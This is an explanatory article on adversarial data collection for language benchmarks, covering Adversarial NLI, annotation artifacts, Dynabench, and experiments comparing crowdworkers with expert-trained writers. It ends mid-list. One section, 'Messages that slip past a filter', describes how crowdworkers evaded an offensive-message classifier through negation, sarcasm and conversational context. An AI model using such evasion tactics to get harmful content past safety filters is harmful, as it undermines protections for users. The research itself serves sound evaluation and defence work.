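# Crowdworkers and experts as authors of tests that expose language model failures

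## How people write test items against a model

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret or produce language. Researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, each pairing a question or other input with the answer that counts as correct. Since the mid-2010s, crowdworkers have written many of these items. Researchers recruit crowdworkers through online platforms that pay people for small tasks, and don't require them to have training in linguistics, machine learning or the subject of the test. From about 2019, some researchers gave crowdworkers the harder task of writing items that a particular model would answer wrongly, which is usually called adversarial annotation. The main alternative is to ask experts, who have research or professional training in language, machine learning or the subject, to write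 items based on a theory of where models should fail.

Two tasks recur in this research. In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two texts, a premise (or context) and a hypothesis. It takes the premise as given and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). In extractive question answering, the model reads a passage and a question, and marks the stretch of the passage that answers the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 such questions on Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

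### Why ordinary crowdsourced benchmarks lost their value

SQuAD workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, asking up to five questions and highlighting the answers, and were paid $9 an hour. Workers on Stanford NLI (SNLI) read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. This was a cheap way to build very large benchmarks, but models caught up with them quickly. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, came out in 2018 with a warning that it was beyond the methods of the day. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that within a year models had no room left to improve on it. GLUE's organisers then asked the field for harder tasks. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that they had to reject most submissions because the model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers.

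Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether high scores meant that models understood the texts. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should do little better than always picking the most common label, which gives about 34% on SNLI. It scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later set with more varied texts, it scored about 53%.

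The clues came from the writers' habits. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for her sticks, and for the neutral hypothesis, that she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the whole set, words like "nobody" and "never" point to contradiction, added purposes point to neutral, and short sentences point to entailment. The instructions may have caused some of these patterns. Their sample entailment for a caption about two running dogs was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment. Such patterns, called annotation artifacts, let a model guess the answer without doing the task.

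To estimate how much of the models' success was guessing, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test items into those their blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second score is still far above chance, so the model had learnt something about inference, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much. Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels. The fault lies in the collection as a whole, even though each item may be correct by itself.

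Artifacts have persisted since that generation of models, and crowdworkers are not their only source. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds them in NLI items that language models wrote. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the answer choices alone on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of ten-choice questions about images. Such a figure needs more careful interpretation now than it did in 2018, because a strong model can sometimes infer the question from the choices, as *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore count a shortcut only when models pick the right choice without seeing the question and also guess the question wrong. Their audit of twelve multiple-choice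 benchmarks, which also checked for writing errors and leaked items, still found widespread flaws, which were more common in crowdsourced and machine-made items than in exams by educators.

### The adversarial loop

Putting a model in front of the writer is an attempt to stop this at the source. If a hypothesis gives its label away, a model that has learnt the usual clues will get it right, and the writer has to think of something else. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the procedure over three rounds, with a stronger model each time:

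1. The worker receives a passage and a target label, for example contradiction.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
3. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees at once how much probability it put on each of the three labels.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
5. If the model chose another label, the worker explains why the target label is right and what may have misled the model. Two other people then check the item. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third breaks the tie.
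6. Items that the checkers confirm can go into the test set. Where the checkers reach no agreement, the researchers throw the item out. Drafts that the model got right become training data for the next round's model.

The term "model in the loop" refers to the third step. A team can also let workers write freely and use a model afterwards to remove the easy items, but then they never learn what kinds of items the model gets wrong.

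For extractive question answering, the loop needs a way to decide whether two marked answers are the same. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the worker writes a question and highlights the answer, and a program measures the word overlap between that answer and the model's. If the overlap is above 40%, the model wins, so "New York City" counts as a match for "New York". If the worker wins, three other people try the question, and the item counts as answerable if at least one of them gives a matching answer. This rule is looser than the one in Adversarial NLI, but a single match is stronger evidence here because a checker can often guess the right one of three labels and will rarely guess the right phrase from a long passage.

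### Starting from a theory instead

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a suspicion that NLI models had learnt to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They had reason to suspect this, since 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data fit that rule and only 261 break it. They wrote sentence templates, half of which follow the rule and half of which break it. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors" but does not entail it. They did the same for two narrower versions of the rule and generated 30,000 pairs in total.

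No model took part in the writing. The theory predicts that a model which follows the rule will get nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other half wrong. That prediction could have failed, but the four models tested behaved much as predicted. An expert's set of this kind can therefore give some evidence about the cause of an error. However, it tests only for weaknesses that the theory suggests, whereas a crowdworker writing against a model can find by chance a weakness that nobody had thought of, often without knowing why the item fooled the model.

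### One item and its error rates

The second round of Adversarial NLI contains an item about melee weapons. The passage, from Wikipedia, defines them as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting and contrasts them with ranged weapons, which work from a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled it entailment. Most of the statement's content words occur in the passage, which may have misled the model, though one item isn't enough to confirm this.

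The first checker chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction. Neutral is defensible because the passage says what melee weapons are for but does not strictly rule out that some of them also work at a distance. A linguist who later examined the item tagged it "exhaustification", which Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, define as the assumption that whatever a text does not mention is impossible. The two checkers who chose contradiction presumably made that assumption and the other did not.

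Researchers count such items in two ways:

- raw error rate = items on which the model disagrees with the writer ÷ all items submitted
- verified error rate = items on which the model is wrong and other people confirm the writer's answer ÷ all items submitted

The melee item counts towards both rates. Had the third checker chosen neutral, two checkers would have overruled the writer, and the item would have counted only towards the raw rate. That would have been a little unfair to the writer, because although the people disagreed about the right answer, only the model chose entailment, so it was wrong either way.

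The unverified and verified error rates can differ widely. In the first round of Adversarial NLI they were about 30% and 18%, so more than a third of the apparent model errors failed verification. The verified rate is more trustworthy, and *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest for question writers that ranked teams by it. But the verified rate still depends on the writer and the passage as well as the model. Nie and colleagues treat a falling rate as a sign of a better model only on the assumption that the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay the same, and Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing rates across tasks with different interfaces and models. When two groups of writers test the same model on the same passages, the rate can be used to compare the writers.

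Neither rate measures how hard the finished items are for people, so researchers use the human–model gap, which is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same items, in percentage points. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) had ten people answer each of several hundred multiple-choice questions. They used four of the ten answers, together with the question writer's, to determine the correct answer, and the other six to estimate human accuracy independently. On questions from workers without special training or feedback, people scored 95.9% and the model RoBERTa 87.2%, a gap of 8.7 points. On the questions where the annotators were unanimous, people scored 99.1% and the model 92.1%, a gap of 7.0 points. Interpreting a gap therefore requires knowing which items were included.

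### Four qualities of a test item

A test item can have at least four separate strengths, so beating a model is not enough to make it good. Different kinds of author supply different strengths.

An item that *defeats the model* has defeated only one model at one time, and a later model may answer it easily. Item response theory, a statistical method, gives a more stable measure of difficulty by estimating it from the answers of many test-takers. Bowman and Dahl go further and call failure by current models "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

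If people don't agree on an item's answer, a model's "error" may be the writer's mistake or a fair reading of an unclear sentence. The checks in the loop prevent many of these problems, but not all. In the Adversarial NLI development sets, which contain only confirmed items, Williams and colleagues found about 3% of items ambiguous and disputed the labels of about another 3%.

Whether a test item represents the task depends on the other items in the set. A set made up only of one model's failures leaves out everything that model does well, including skills the task needs. In a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Bowman argued that this can skew a test set away from the intended task and can push systems similar to the current best ones down the rankings. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language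 Understanding*, add that difficulty is misleading unless it comes from the ability under test. Kiela and colleagues concede the risk of unnatural data and recommend mixing adversarial items with ordinary ones, but they care most about the worst case, since that is what matters when the public uses a critical system. Bowman's objection is strong against using such a set to rank models, but much weaker against using it to find faults, which Bowman accepts.

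Finally, an item may *show what went wrong*. The doctors-and-lawyer sentences do this well because they were built around one suspected error. Crowdworkers' items mostly need an expert to analyze them afterwards. Williams and colleagues had a linguist sort the 3,200 development items of Adversarial NLI by 40 types of reasoning, which took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 of them and agreed on 92% of the broad tags and 75% of the finer ones. The tags record what a person has to work out to reach the right label. "Exhaustification", for example, is the step a reader must take to see a contradiction in the melee statement. It would take more items, written for the purpose, to find out whether the model failed at that step or was only matching words.

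## Collection campaigns: how often crowdworkers defeat a model

Several teams ran the adversarial loop on a large scale between 2019 and 2021 and counted how often their writers beat the model. Those counts are the closest thing to a base rate for this kind of work, but they are observational, because the teams wanted to build data sets and changed the set-up as they went.

### Adversarial NLI

The largest campaign produced about 169,000 items in three rounds. Nie and colleagues recruited the writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In round 1 the workers used short extracts from Wikipedia and tried to defeat BERT, a Google model from 2018, which the team had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2 the team switched to RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, and added the round-1 items to its training data. The team also trained several copies from different random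 starting points and picked one at random to answer each draft, so that a worker could not win by learning the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa again, with the round-2 items added to its training data, and the passages included news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and confirmed wins earned a bonus.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
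|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies, retrained | |
| Tries allowed per passage | 5 | 10 | 10 | |
| Items collected (approx.) | 19,000 | 47,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 |
| Raw error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 18.54% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 9.52% |
| Verified ÷ raw | 62% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 5.7 (3) |
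| Seconds per verified item, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 283 (156) |
| Writer's time at $15 an hour | $0.83 | $1.48 | $1.18 | $1.18 |

Almost one submission in five exposed a confirmed model error in round 1, compared with one in twelve in round 2. The verified rate rose slightly in round 3 because that round included new kinds of passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.92%.

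Checking confirmed only about half of the claimed errors (9.52 of 18.54 percentage points). The confirmed share fell after round 1 because confirmed errors became rarer much faster than unconfirmed claims did. Unconfirmed claims fell slightly, from 11.4% of all submissions in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3, so the lower share doesn't mean that the writers became more careless. When a model makes few mistakes, a larger part of its disagreements with the writers comes from faulty or debatable items, so checking matters more.

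The surviving items seem about as clear as ordinary ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.68 and 0.72 in the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. Still, a confirmed answer is only what a few people agreed on at the time. One item from round 2 concerns *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The worker wrote that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and two checkers accepted this as definitely true, which it was in 2019. A model that rejects the statement now is right but will be scored as wrong.

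The loop was supposed to prevent annotation artifacts, and it partly did. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI without their premises. This hypothesis-only model scored between 29% and 33% on the three new test sets, no better than guessing, so the old clues no longer worked. But when its training also included the new items, it scored 50%, 46% and 43%, because the workers had left new clues. In rounds 2 and 3, a full model trained on the same items, with the passages included, scored only about two points higher. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the items are, but it also means that much of the full model's score may have come from clues.

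### What a confirmed error costs

The last row of the table is a rough estimate of what writers' labour costs per confirmed item, at an illustrative $15 an hour. It leaves out checkers' pay and bonuses. It may also leave out many failed attempts, because the paper's column heading gives the times as time per verified item, but the text describes them as the time spent on each passage until the worker beat the model or ran out of tries.

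If the text is right, it is safer to calculate the cost of a confirmed error from the time spent on a single draft. In round 2, a draft took about 56 seconds (355 ÷ 6.4). At a verified rate of 8.07%, a worker needed an average of 12.4 drafts for one confirmed error, or about 11.5 minutes of work costing $2.87. The same calculation gives $1.33 for round 1 and $2.15 for round 3.

According to spending figures that the teams gave Kiela and colleagues, an Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. The Adversarial NLI figure is lower than most of the estimates above, so either the workers earned less than $15 an hour or the average includes cheap items that never beat the model. Kiela and colleagues concede that the price will rise as models improve, but they think adversarial items may stay useful for longer, in which case the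 extra cost "could turn out to be a bargain".

Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has a long way to go if even "untrained annotators" can fool groups of leading models "with relative ease". "Relative ease" fits poorly with the writing in rounds 2 and 3, where about eleven drafts in twelve failed to produce a confirmed error. The writers also had considerable help, since they saw the model's probabilities after each draft and could try ten times. They were "untrained" only in that nobody had taught them linguistics. They had passed qualifications to take part, and working through many passages with instant feedback is itself some training. The claim of ease is better supported in terms of money, since two or three dollars' worth of a non-specialist's time was enough to find a confirmed fault in one of the best language models of 2019.

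### Three models, one task

Bartolo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in extractive question answering, giving crowdworkers the same task at the same pay against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is older than BERT and much weaker. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the three models scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer. For each model, the team collected 12,000 questions that the model got wrong.

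The researchers required workers to live in Canada, the UK or the US, to have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and to have had more than 98% of their past work approved. Candidates then did a training exercise that ended with a full task against BiDAF. The researchers read the results themselves and admitted those who passed. They kept sampling everyone's work afterwards, and if a worker's success rate in these reviews fell below 80%, they discarded everything that worker had written. They also tried accepting only workers with Amazon's "Master" status, but quality didn't noticeably improve and the work came in almost 90% more slowly.

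| Model attacked | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Minutes per task (up to five winning questions) | 9.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Winning questions another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human score on the answerable test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Workers earned $2 per task, or roughly $13 an hour when writing questions against BiDAF and $10 an hour against the other two models. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including training and checking.

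Multiplying the first row by the third gives a verified error rate of 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa, though these figures are rough because the team checked only the validation and test questions. Workers in Adversarial NLI achieved about 8% against RoBERTa. This fourfold difference doesn't reflect only the writers' skill. The question writers faced a RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD, whereas the one in Adversarial NLI had already learnt from a round of attacks. There are also many more ways to pick the wrong words from a passage than to pick the wrong one of three labels.

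The last two rows of the table show that the stronger the model, the more often the questions that defeated it also defeated people. Some of these questions were presumably just hard or unclear, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty and data quality become hard to tell apart at this point. Their answerability check removed the worst cases, probably along with some valid questions.

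The team also tested how much a crowdworker's win depends on the particular training run. Each model had, by construction, answered every question in its own set wrong. When the team retrained the models on the same data with a different random start, the new copies answered 11% (BiDAF), 20% (BERT) and 16% (RoBERTa) of their validation questions exactly right. So between a tenth and a fifth of the wins depended on the random start of the original run. Better models could answer many of the remaining questions. After training on SQuAD and all three new collections, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, compared with a human score of 78.5.

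### Messages that slip past a filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to defeat a BERT-based classifier that flags offensive messages. Workers had to write messages that nobody should send to a friendly stranger online but that the classifier would label safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. After every round, the team retrained the classifier on the successful messages. From round 2 onwards, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

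The average score was 4.56 out of 5 in round 1, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Each win depended on the worker's own judgement that the message was offensive, so these scores correspond to a raw, unverified error rate.

In the fourth round, the team showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score went back up to 2.89, even though workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. Context lets people be rude with harmless words. One worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count" to a person who had just said that they love to read. The classifier had improved against single messages in the first three rounds, but workers quickly found a way around it once they had something to reply to. How quickly is uncertain, because Dinan and colleagues also report that 76.8% of messages in this round got past both classifiers. With two tries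 per point, that rate should have produced a score of about 4.7.

This campaign included something that the others lacked, a comparison set of 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had the same instructions but no model to beat. People who did not know which set a message came from then described 100 from the comparison set and 100 from round 1:

| | No model to beat | Model to beat |
|---|---|---|
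| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

Here the model clearly changed what people wrote. Swearing didn't fool the classifier, so they stopped swearing and had to be offensive in other ways. The samples are small, but the difference in profanity is what one would expect if the loop works as intended.

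### Dynabench

Each of these campaigns ended when the team had enough data. By 2020 researchers at Facebook AI and several universities had built Dynabench, a public website where the loop could in principle run forever, with a new round starting against improved models whenever models solved the previous one. Kiela and colleagues designed it for volunteers and linguists as well as paid crowdworkers, and it showed them which words had influenced the model's answer. Fu, Xu and colleagues had already tried a similar aid in *Challenge AI's Mind* (2018), with crowdworkers attacking a model that classified opinions as positive or negative. Colouring each word by its effect on the prediction helped the workers find specific kinds of error faster.

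Dynabench opened with four tasks, and Kiela and colleagues give verified error rates of 33% to 44% for them. These figures need caution, because three of the four disagree with the papers that describe the data:

| Task | Rate given for Dynabench | Rate in the data set's own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 9.52% (verified, three rounds) |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | about 19% (workers' round) |
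| Hate speech | 43.90% | 36.6% (model errors, all rounds) |

The inference task had gained only about 1,000 items since Adversarial NLI, far too few to raise the rate from under 10% to 33%. For sentiment and hate speech, Kiela and colleagues report the same number of items as the data sets' own papers. They do not explain why the rates differ, and the data sets' papers, which break the rates down by round, are the better source for them.

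For the hate-speech dataset in *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour instead of using crowdworkers. They trained the annotators and met with them regularly over four months. The annotators tried to write posts that a classifier would wrongly label as hateful or not hateful. They succeeded with 54.7% of entries in round 1, and with 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds.

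The rate levelled off even though the classifier's score on an independent test kept improving, from 60% in round 1 to 95% in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues attributed this to the writers also getting better. In the early rounds, annotators had an easy way to fool the model, which was to reuse a sentence pattern that worked and change only the name of the group, until the team banned such templates. The later entries were subtler, and people agreed about them less. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Bartolo and colleagues had similarly found that questions that fool a better model are often harder for people too.

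For sentiment, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) began *DynaSent* by searching restaurant and shop reviews for sentences that a classifier had probably misread, rather than asking people to write new ones. Half of the sample consisted of sentences that the classifier had called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five crowdworkers then labelled each sentence. For 47% of the sentences, a majority chose positive, negative or neutral and the classifier had chosen a different label.

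The team trained a new classifier on these sentences and asked crowdworkers to write against it on Dynabench. This time the success rate was about 19%. Potts and colleagues suggest that the new classifier was hard to fool and that some workers misunderstood the goal, submitting sentences that it got right. They also point to workers who wrote sentences with mixed feelings, such as "The place was somewhat good and not well". The classifier had no "mixed" label, and a sentence that the checkers labeled mixed did not count as a success. Because the two classifiers differed, comparing the two rates doesn't show whether searching for sentences is better than writing them. Searching still looks like a serious alternative, since workers only have to label sentences that somebody wrote for a real purpose.

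The sentiment team also compared workers who wrote sentences from scratch with workers who could edit a sentence from a real review. Those who wrote from scratch tended to find one trick and repeat it, such as reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it ("They said it would be great, but they were wrong"). The edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and looked more like real reviews. After a pilot, the team kept only the editing version and put the from-scratch sentences in the training data so that they could not distort the test.

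Dynabench gradually expanded, and fooling models became one of several uses of the site. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs submitted models in the cloud and measures their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier for other researchers to set up tasks. Facebook then handed the platform, which had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples, to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its benchmarks of machine-learning hardware. MLCommons planned mainly to host other groups' benchmarks and a competition on data set quality.

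### Why these rates cannot rank the writers

The falling rates partly reflect better models, but in Adversarial NLI nearly everything else changed too. Round 2 used a different model, paid workers more and doubled the limit on tries from five to ten. The higher limit alone can lower the error rate, because a passage on which the worker never fools the model adds ten failed drafts to the count instead of five.

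The passages also influence what the workers find. Most Wikipedia articles give dates in their first line. Nie and colleagues had samples of 500 items analysed, and 38% of those from round 1 and 32% of those from round 2 depended on numbers, mostly dates and ages. The share was much lower in round 3, which used a mixture of sources. A team that had started with fiction would have reported different weaknesses, and perhaps a different rate of defeating the model.

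The writers also changed. People who stay with a project learn what works, as the hate-speech annotators did, and those who keep failing may leave. Bartolo and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the task and the pay fixed, so their drop from 59.4% to 44.0% probably reflects differences between the three models they tested. They did not compare crowdworkers with experts.

None of these campaigns had experts and crowdworkers write against the same model on the same passages. Kiela and colleagues pointed to crowdworkers' low success rates in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI and expected linguists to do much better. They also predicted that linguists who know how to probe a model would become "essential", but offered no data for either prediction.

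The hate-speech annotators are the closest substitute, since they had training and expert supervision. In their last round they defeated the model 27.7% of the time, well above the 17.5% raw rate in the last round of Adversarial NLI. But they attacked a different kind of model on a different task, and about half of their entries after round 1 were small edits of existing texts, made without seeing the model's answer. The gap could come from the training, the task or the classifier, and the two campaigns provide no way to separate these effects.

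## Controlled experiments: training, expert feedback and a model to beat

In 2021, several teams ran controlled experiments that could separate such effects. Each team divided one pool of crowdworkers into groups and gave every group the same writing task under different conditions, such as with feedback from experts or a model to beat. The researchers assigned people at random or, in one case, matched the groups by skill, so the groups should have been about equally good at the start. A later difference between their questions probably comes from the conditions.

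### Four ways to run the same task

The gap of 8.7 points that Nangia and colleagues measured on questions from workers without training or feedback comes from the baseline group of a randomised trial. All the workers in the trial read short texts, such as telephone conversations, travel writing and government documents, and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each, with four answers to choose from. They had no model to beat. The instructions asked for wrong answers that would look right to someone who hadn't read carefully. The four groups differed in what came with this task:

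- The baseline group only wrote questions.
- The justification group also wrote one to three sentences about each question, explaining how to reach the answer and what made it hard.
- The expert-feedback group did a tutorial and three practice rounds. Three researchers with experience in language understanding graded the work after each stage, and only the better writers could continue.
- The crowd-feedback group went through the same stages, but after the first practice round its best writers took over the grading.

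The graders judged whether a question had one clear answer, how closely a person would have to read to find it, how creative the question was and whether the wrong answers were distracting. After each practice round, the remaining workers learnt how their scores compared with the average and which of their questions had scored best and worst. The top 60% advanced from the tutorial and the top 80% from each practice round. Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, 20% qualified for the final round. Only questions from that round went into the finished sets, which had about 1,500 questions per group.

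Ten other people then answered 500 questions from each group. The fairest comparison uses only the unanimous questions (those on which the writer and four of the ten agreed), because an unclear question can make a model look worse than it is.

| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous questions (of 500) | 340 | 307 | 277 | 271 |
| Human accuracy on these | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
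| RoBERTa's accuracy | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| Human–model gap, RoBERTa | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Human–model gap, UnifiedQA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback doubled RoBERTa's gap and more than doubled the gap for UnifiedQA, a stronger model trained on 15 question-answering data sets. But people agreed unanimously on only 271 of the 500 questions, compared with 340 in the baseline group, and Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.81 to 0.67. Nangia and colleagues suggest that people make more mistakes on harder questions, though they accept that some of the disputed questions may be ambiguous. With the disputed questions included, expert feedback gave no advantage against UnifiedQA (a gap of 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the baseline), because human accuracy fell as well. A team that wants to benefit from this kind of training therefore has to pay for several checkers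 per question and discard many questions.

Feedback from other crowdworkers was much less useful. It widened the gap for RoBERTa but not for UnifiedQA, which did almost as well as people on the unanimous questions. This is probably because crowdworkers graded less reliably. Experts grading the same question had an agreement of 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Workers can't learn much from near-random grades, which are also a poor basis for choosing who stays. The practice rounds support this explanation. Estimates from item response theory show that the difficulty of this group's questions rose most right after the only practice round graded by experts.

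Written justifications did not help either. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them and found that about 48% were copies or near-copies of others, nearly all of them trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were mostly thoughtful. Nobody graded the justifications or made further work depend on them, so a stricter version might work better.

The trial does not show whether the expert-feedback group improved because the workers learnt something or because the researchers removed the weaker ones, since every stage combined feedback with removal. Randomisation makes the comparison between whole procedures fair, but the people who wrote the final questions were a small, selected part of their original group, while the baseline group had no such selection. Separating the two effects would require another group in which experts graded and removed workers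 in the same way but never told them why. If selection alone explains the improvement, teams could avoid the cost of writing individual feedback.

### What a hard question costs

Nangia and colleagues paid $1.75 per question in the baseline group and $2 in the justification group. Including the practice rounds, a finished question cost $3.76 in the expert-feedback group, or $4.23 if the experts' time is counted at the cost of a US PhD student. Crowd feedback was more expensive, at $5 per question, because the workers who did the grading also had to be paid. These figures exclude the platform's fees and the pay of the people who checked the finished questions.

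A question is only useful as a test of RoBERTa if its answer is clear and RoBERTa gets it wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what one such question costs, which the paper itself does not give:

| | Baseline | Expert feedback, training included | Expert feedback, training already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 500 questions | $875 | $2,115 | $875 |
| Unanimous questions | 340 | 271 | 271 |
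| RoBERTa's error rate on these | 7.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Clear questions that RoBERTa fails | 26.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Cost of each | $33 | $53 | $22 |

At the size of this study, training was a bad bargain on writing costs alone. But a team has to train its writers only once. If the total cost of training stays fixed however many questions the writers go on to produce, there is a size above which the trained group becomes cheaper:

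break-even size = total training cost ÷ (cost per question × (trained yield ÷ baseline yield − 1))

Training cost about $3,900, or an extra $2.48 for each of 1,580 questions. The trained group's yield of hard, clear questions was 1.47 times the baseline's (39.6 ÷ 26.9). At $1.75 per question, training would therefore break even at about 4,700 questions. Either method would then produce about 370 hard questions for roughly $12,000, but the baseline group would have to write almost 7,000 questions to do so.

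Including the cost of checking lowers the break-even size considerably. Checkers earned $0.75 for each pair of questions, so the four answers needed to establish unanimity add $1.50 to the cost of a question, which lowers the break-even size to about 2,500 questions. Paying for all ten answers lowers it to about 1,500, slightly fewer than the group produced. Checking a question costs the same whether or not it is useful, so the more a team spends on checking, the more it gains from better writers.

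These estimates assume that trained writers stay as good as they were and don't need replacing, and that the 500 checked questions represent the rest. The counts are also so small that sampling error alone puts a margin of about 16 either way on the difference of 13 hard questions between the two groups. The true difference in yield could therefore be zero, in which case training would never pay for itself. The evidence that trained writers' clear questions are harder is stronger than the evidence that these writers produce more hard questions out of the same total. The prices also depend on the model. UnifiedQA failed about half as many of the clear questions as RoBERTa, which roughly doubles the price of each hard question.

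### How the trained workers' questions differed

Answers in the expert-feedback group averaged 9.1 words, compared with 3.7 in the baseline group. Baseline workers often copied a word or two from the passage, while trained workers paraphrased it in whole sentences. Trained workers also asked more "why" questions and fewer "who" or "when" questions.

The questions themselves were not more original. About 15% of the expert-feedback group's questions could have been asked about any text ("What is the main point of the passage?"), compared with 3% in the baseline group. Nangia and colleagues therefore think the difficulty comes mainly from the answer choices. A vague question can be hard if all four answers sound plausible and only one fits the passage.

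The researchers tested this by training RoBERTa to pick the right answer from the passage and the four answer options, without the question. It was correct 69.9% of the time in the baseline group and 52.0% in the expert-feedback group, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the baseline group, the right answer was evidently often the only one that matched the passage, so a model could find it without the question. Better wrong answers made this shortcut less effective. When the model saw only the answers, its accuracy was about 35% in every group, so feedback did not remove the weaker clues in the answers themselves, such as right answers tending to be longer.

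Steering crowdworkers towards certain types of question, for example about causes or the order of events, may also make questions harder. Two older crowdsourced sets, CosmosQA and QuAIL, took this approach and were harder for the models than anything from this trial. The comparison is loose because those sets also used different texts, but it suggests that experts could spend their time on the instructions instead of grading individual workers.

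### Linguists who rewrite the instructions

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested this approach on natural language inference. They recruited 121 crowdworkers, rated their skill in a trial task and divided them into three groups of similar average skill. Of these workers, 99 went on to take part. Each group wrote about 3,500 items a week for five weeks. Workers read a sentence from *Slate* magazine and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

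The baseline group worked from the same instructions throughout. For the second group, five researchers with graduate training in English syntax and semantics studied each week's items and changed the task for the following week. They did this in two ways:

- They banned words that gave the label away. By the fifth week, workers could not use "never", "no" or "not" in an incorrect statement, or "some" and "people" in a correct one.
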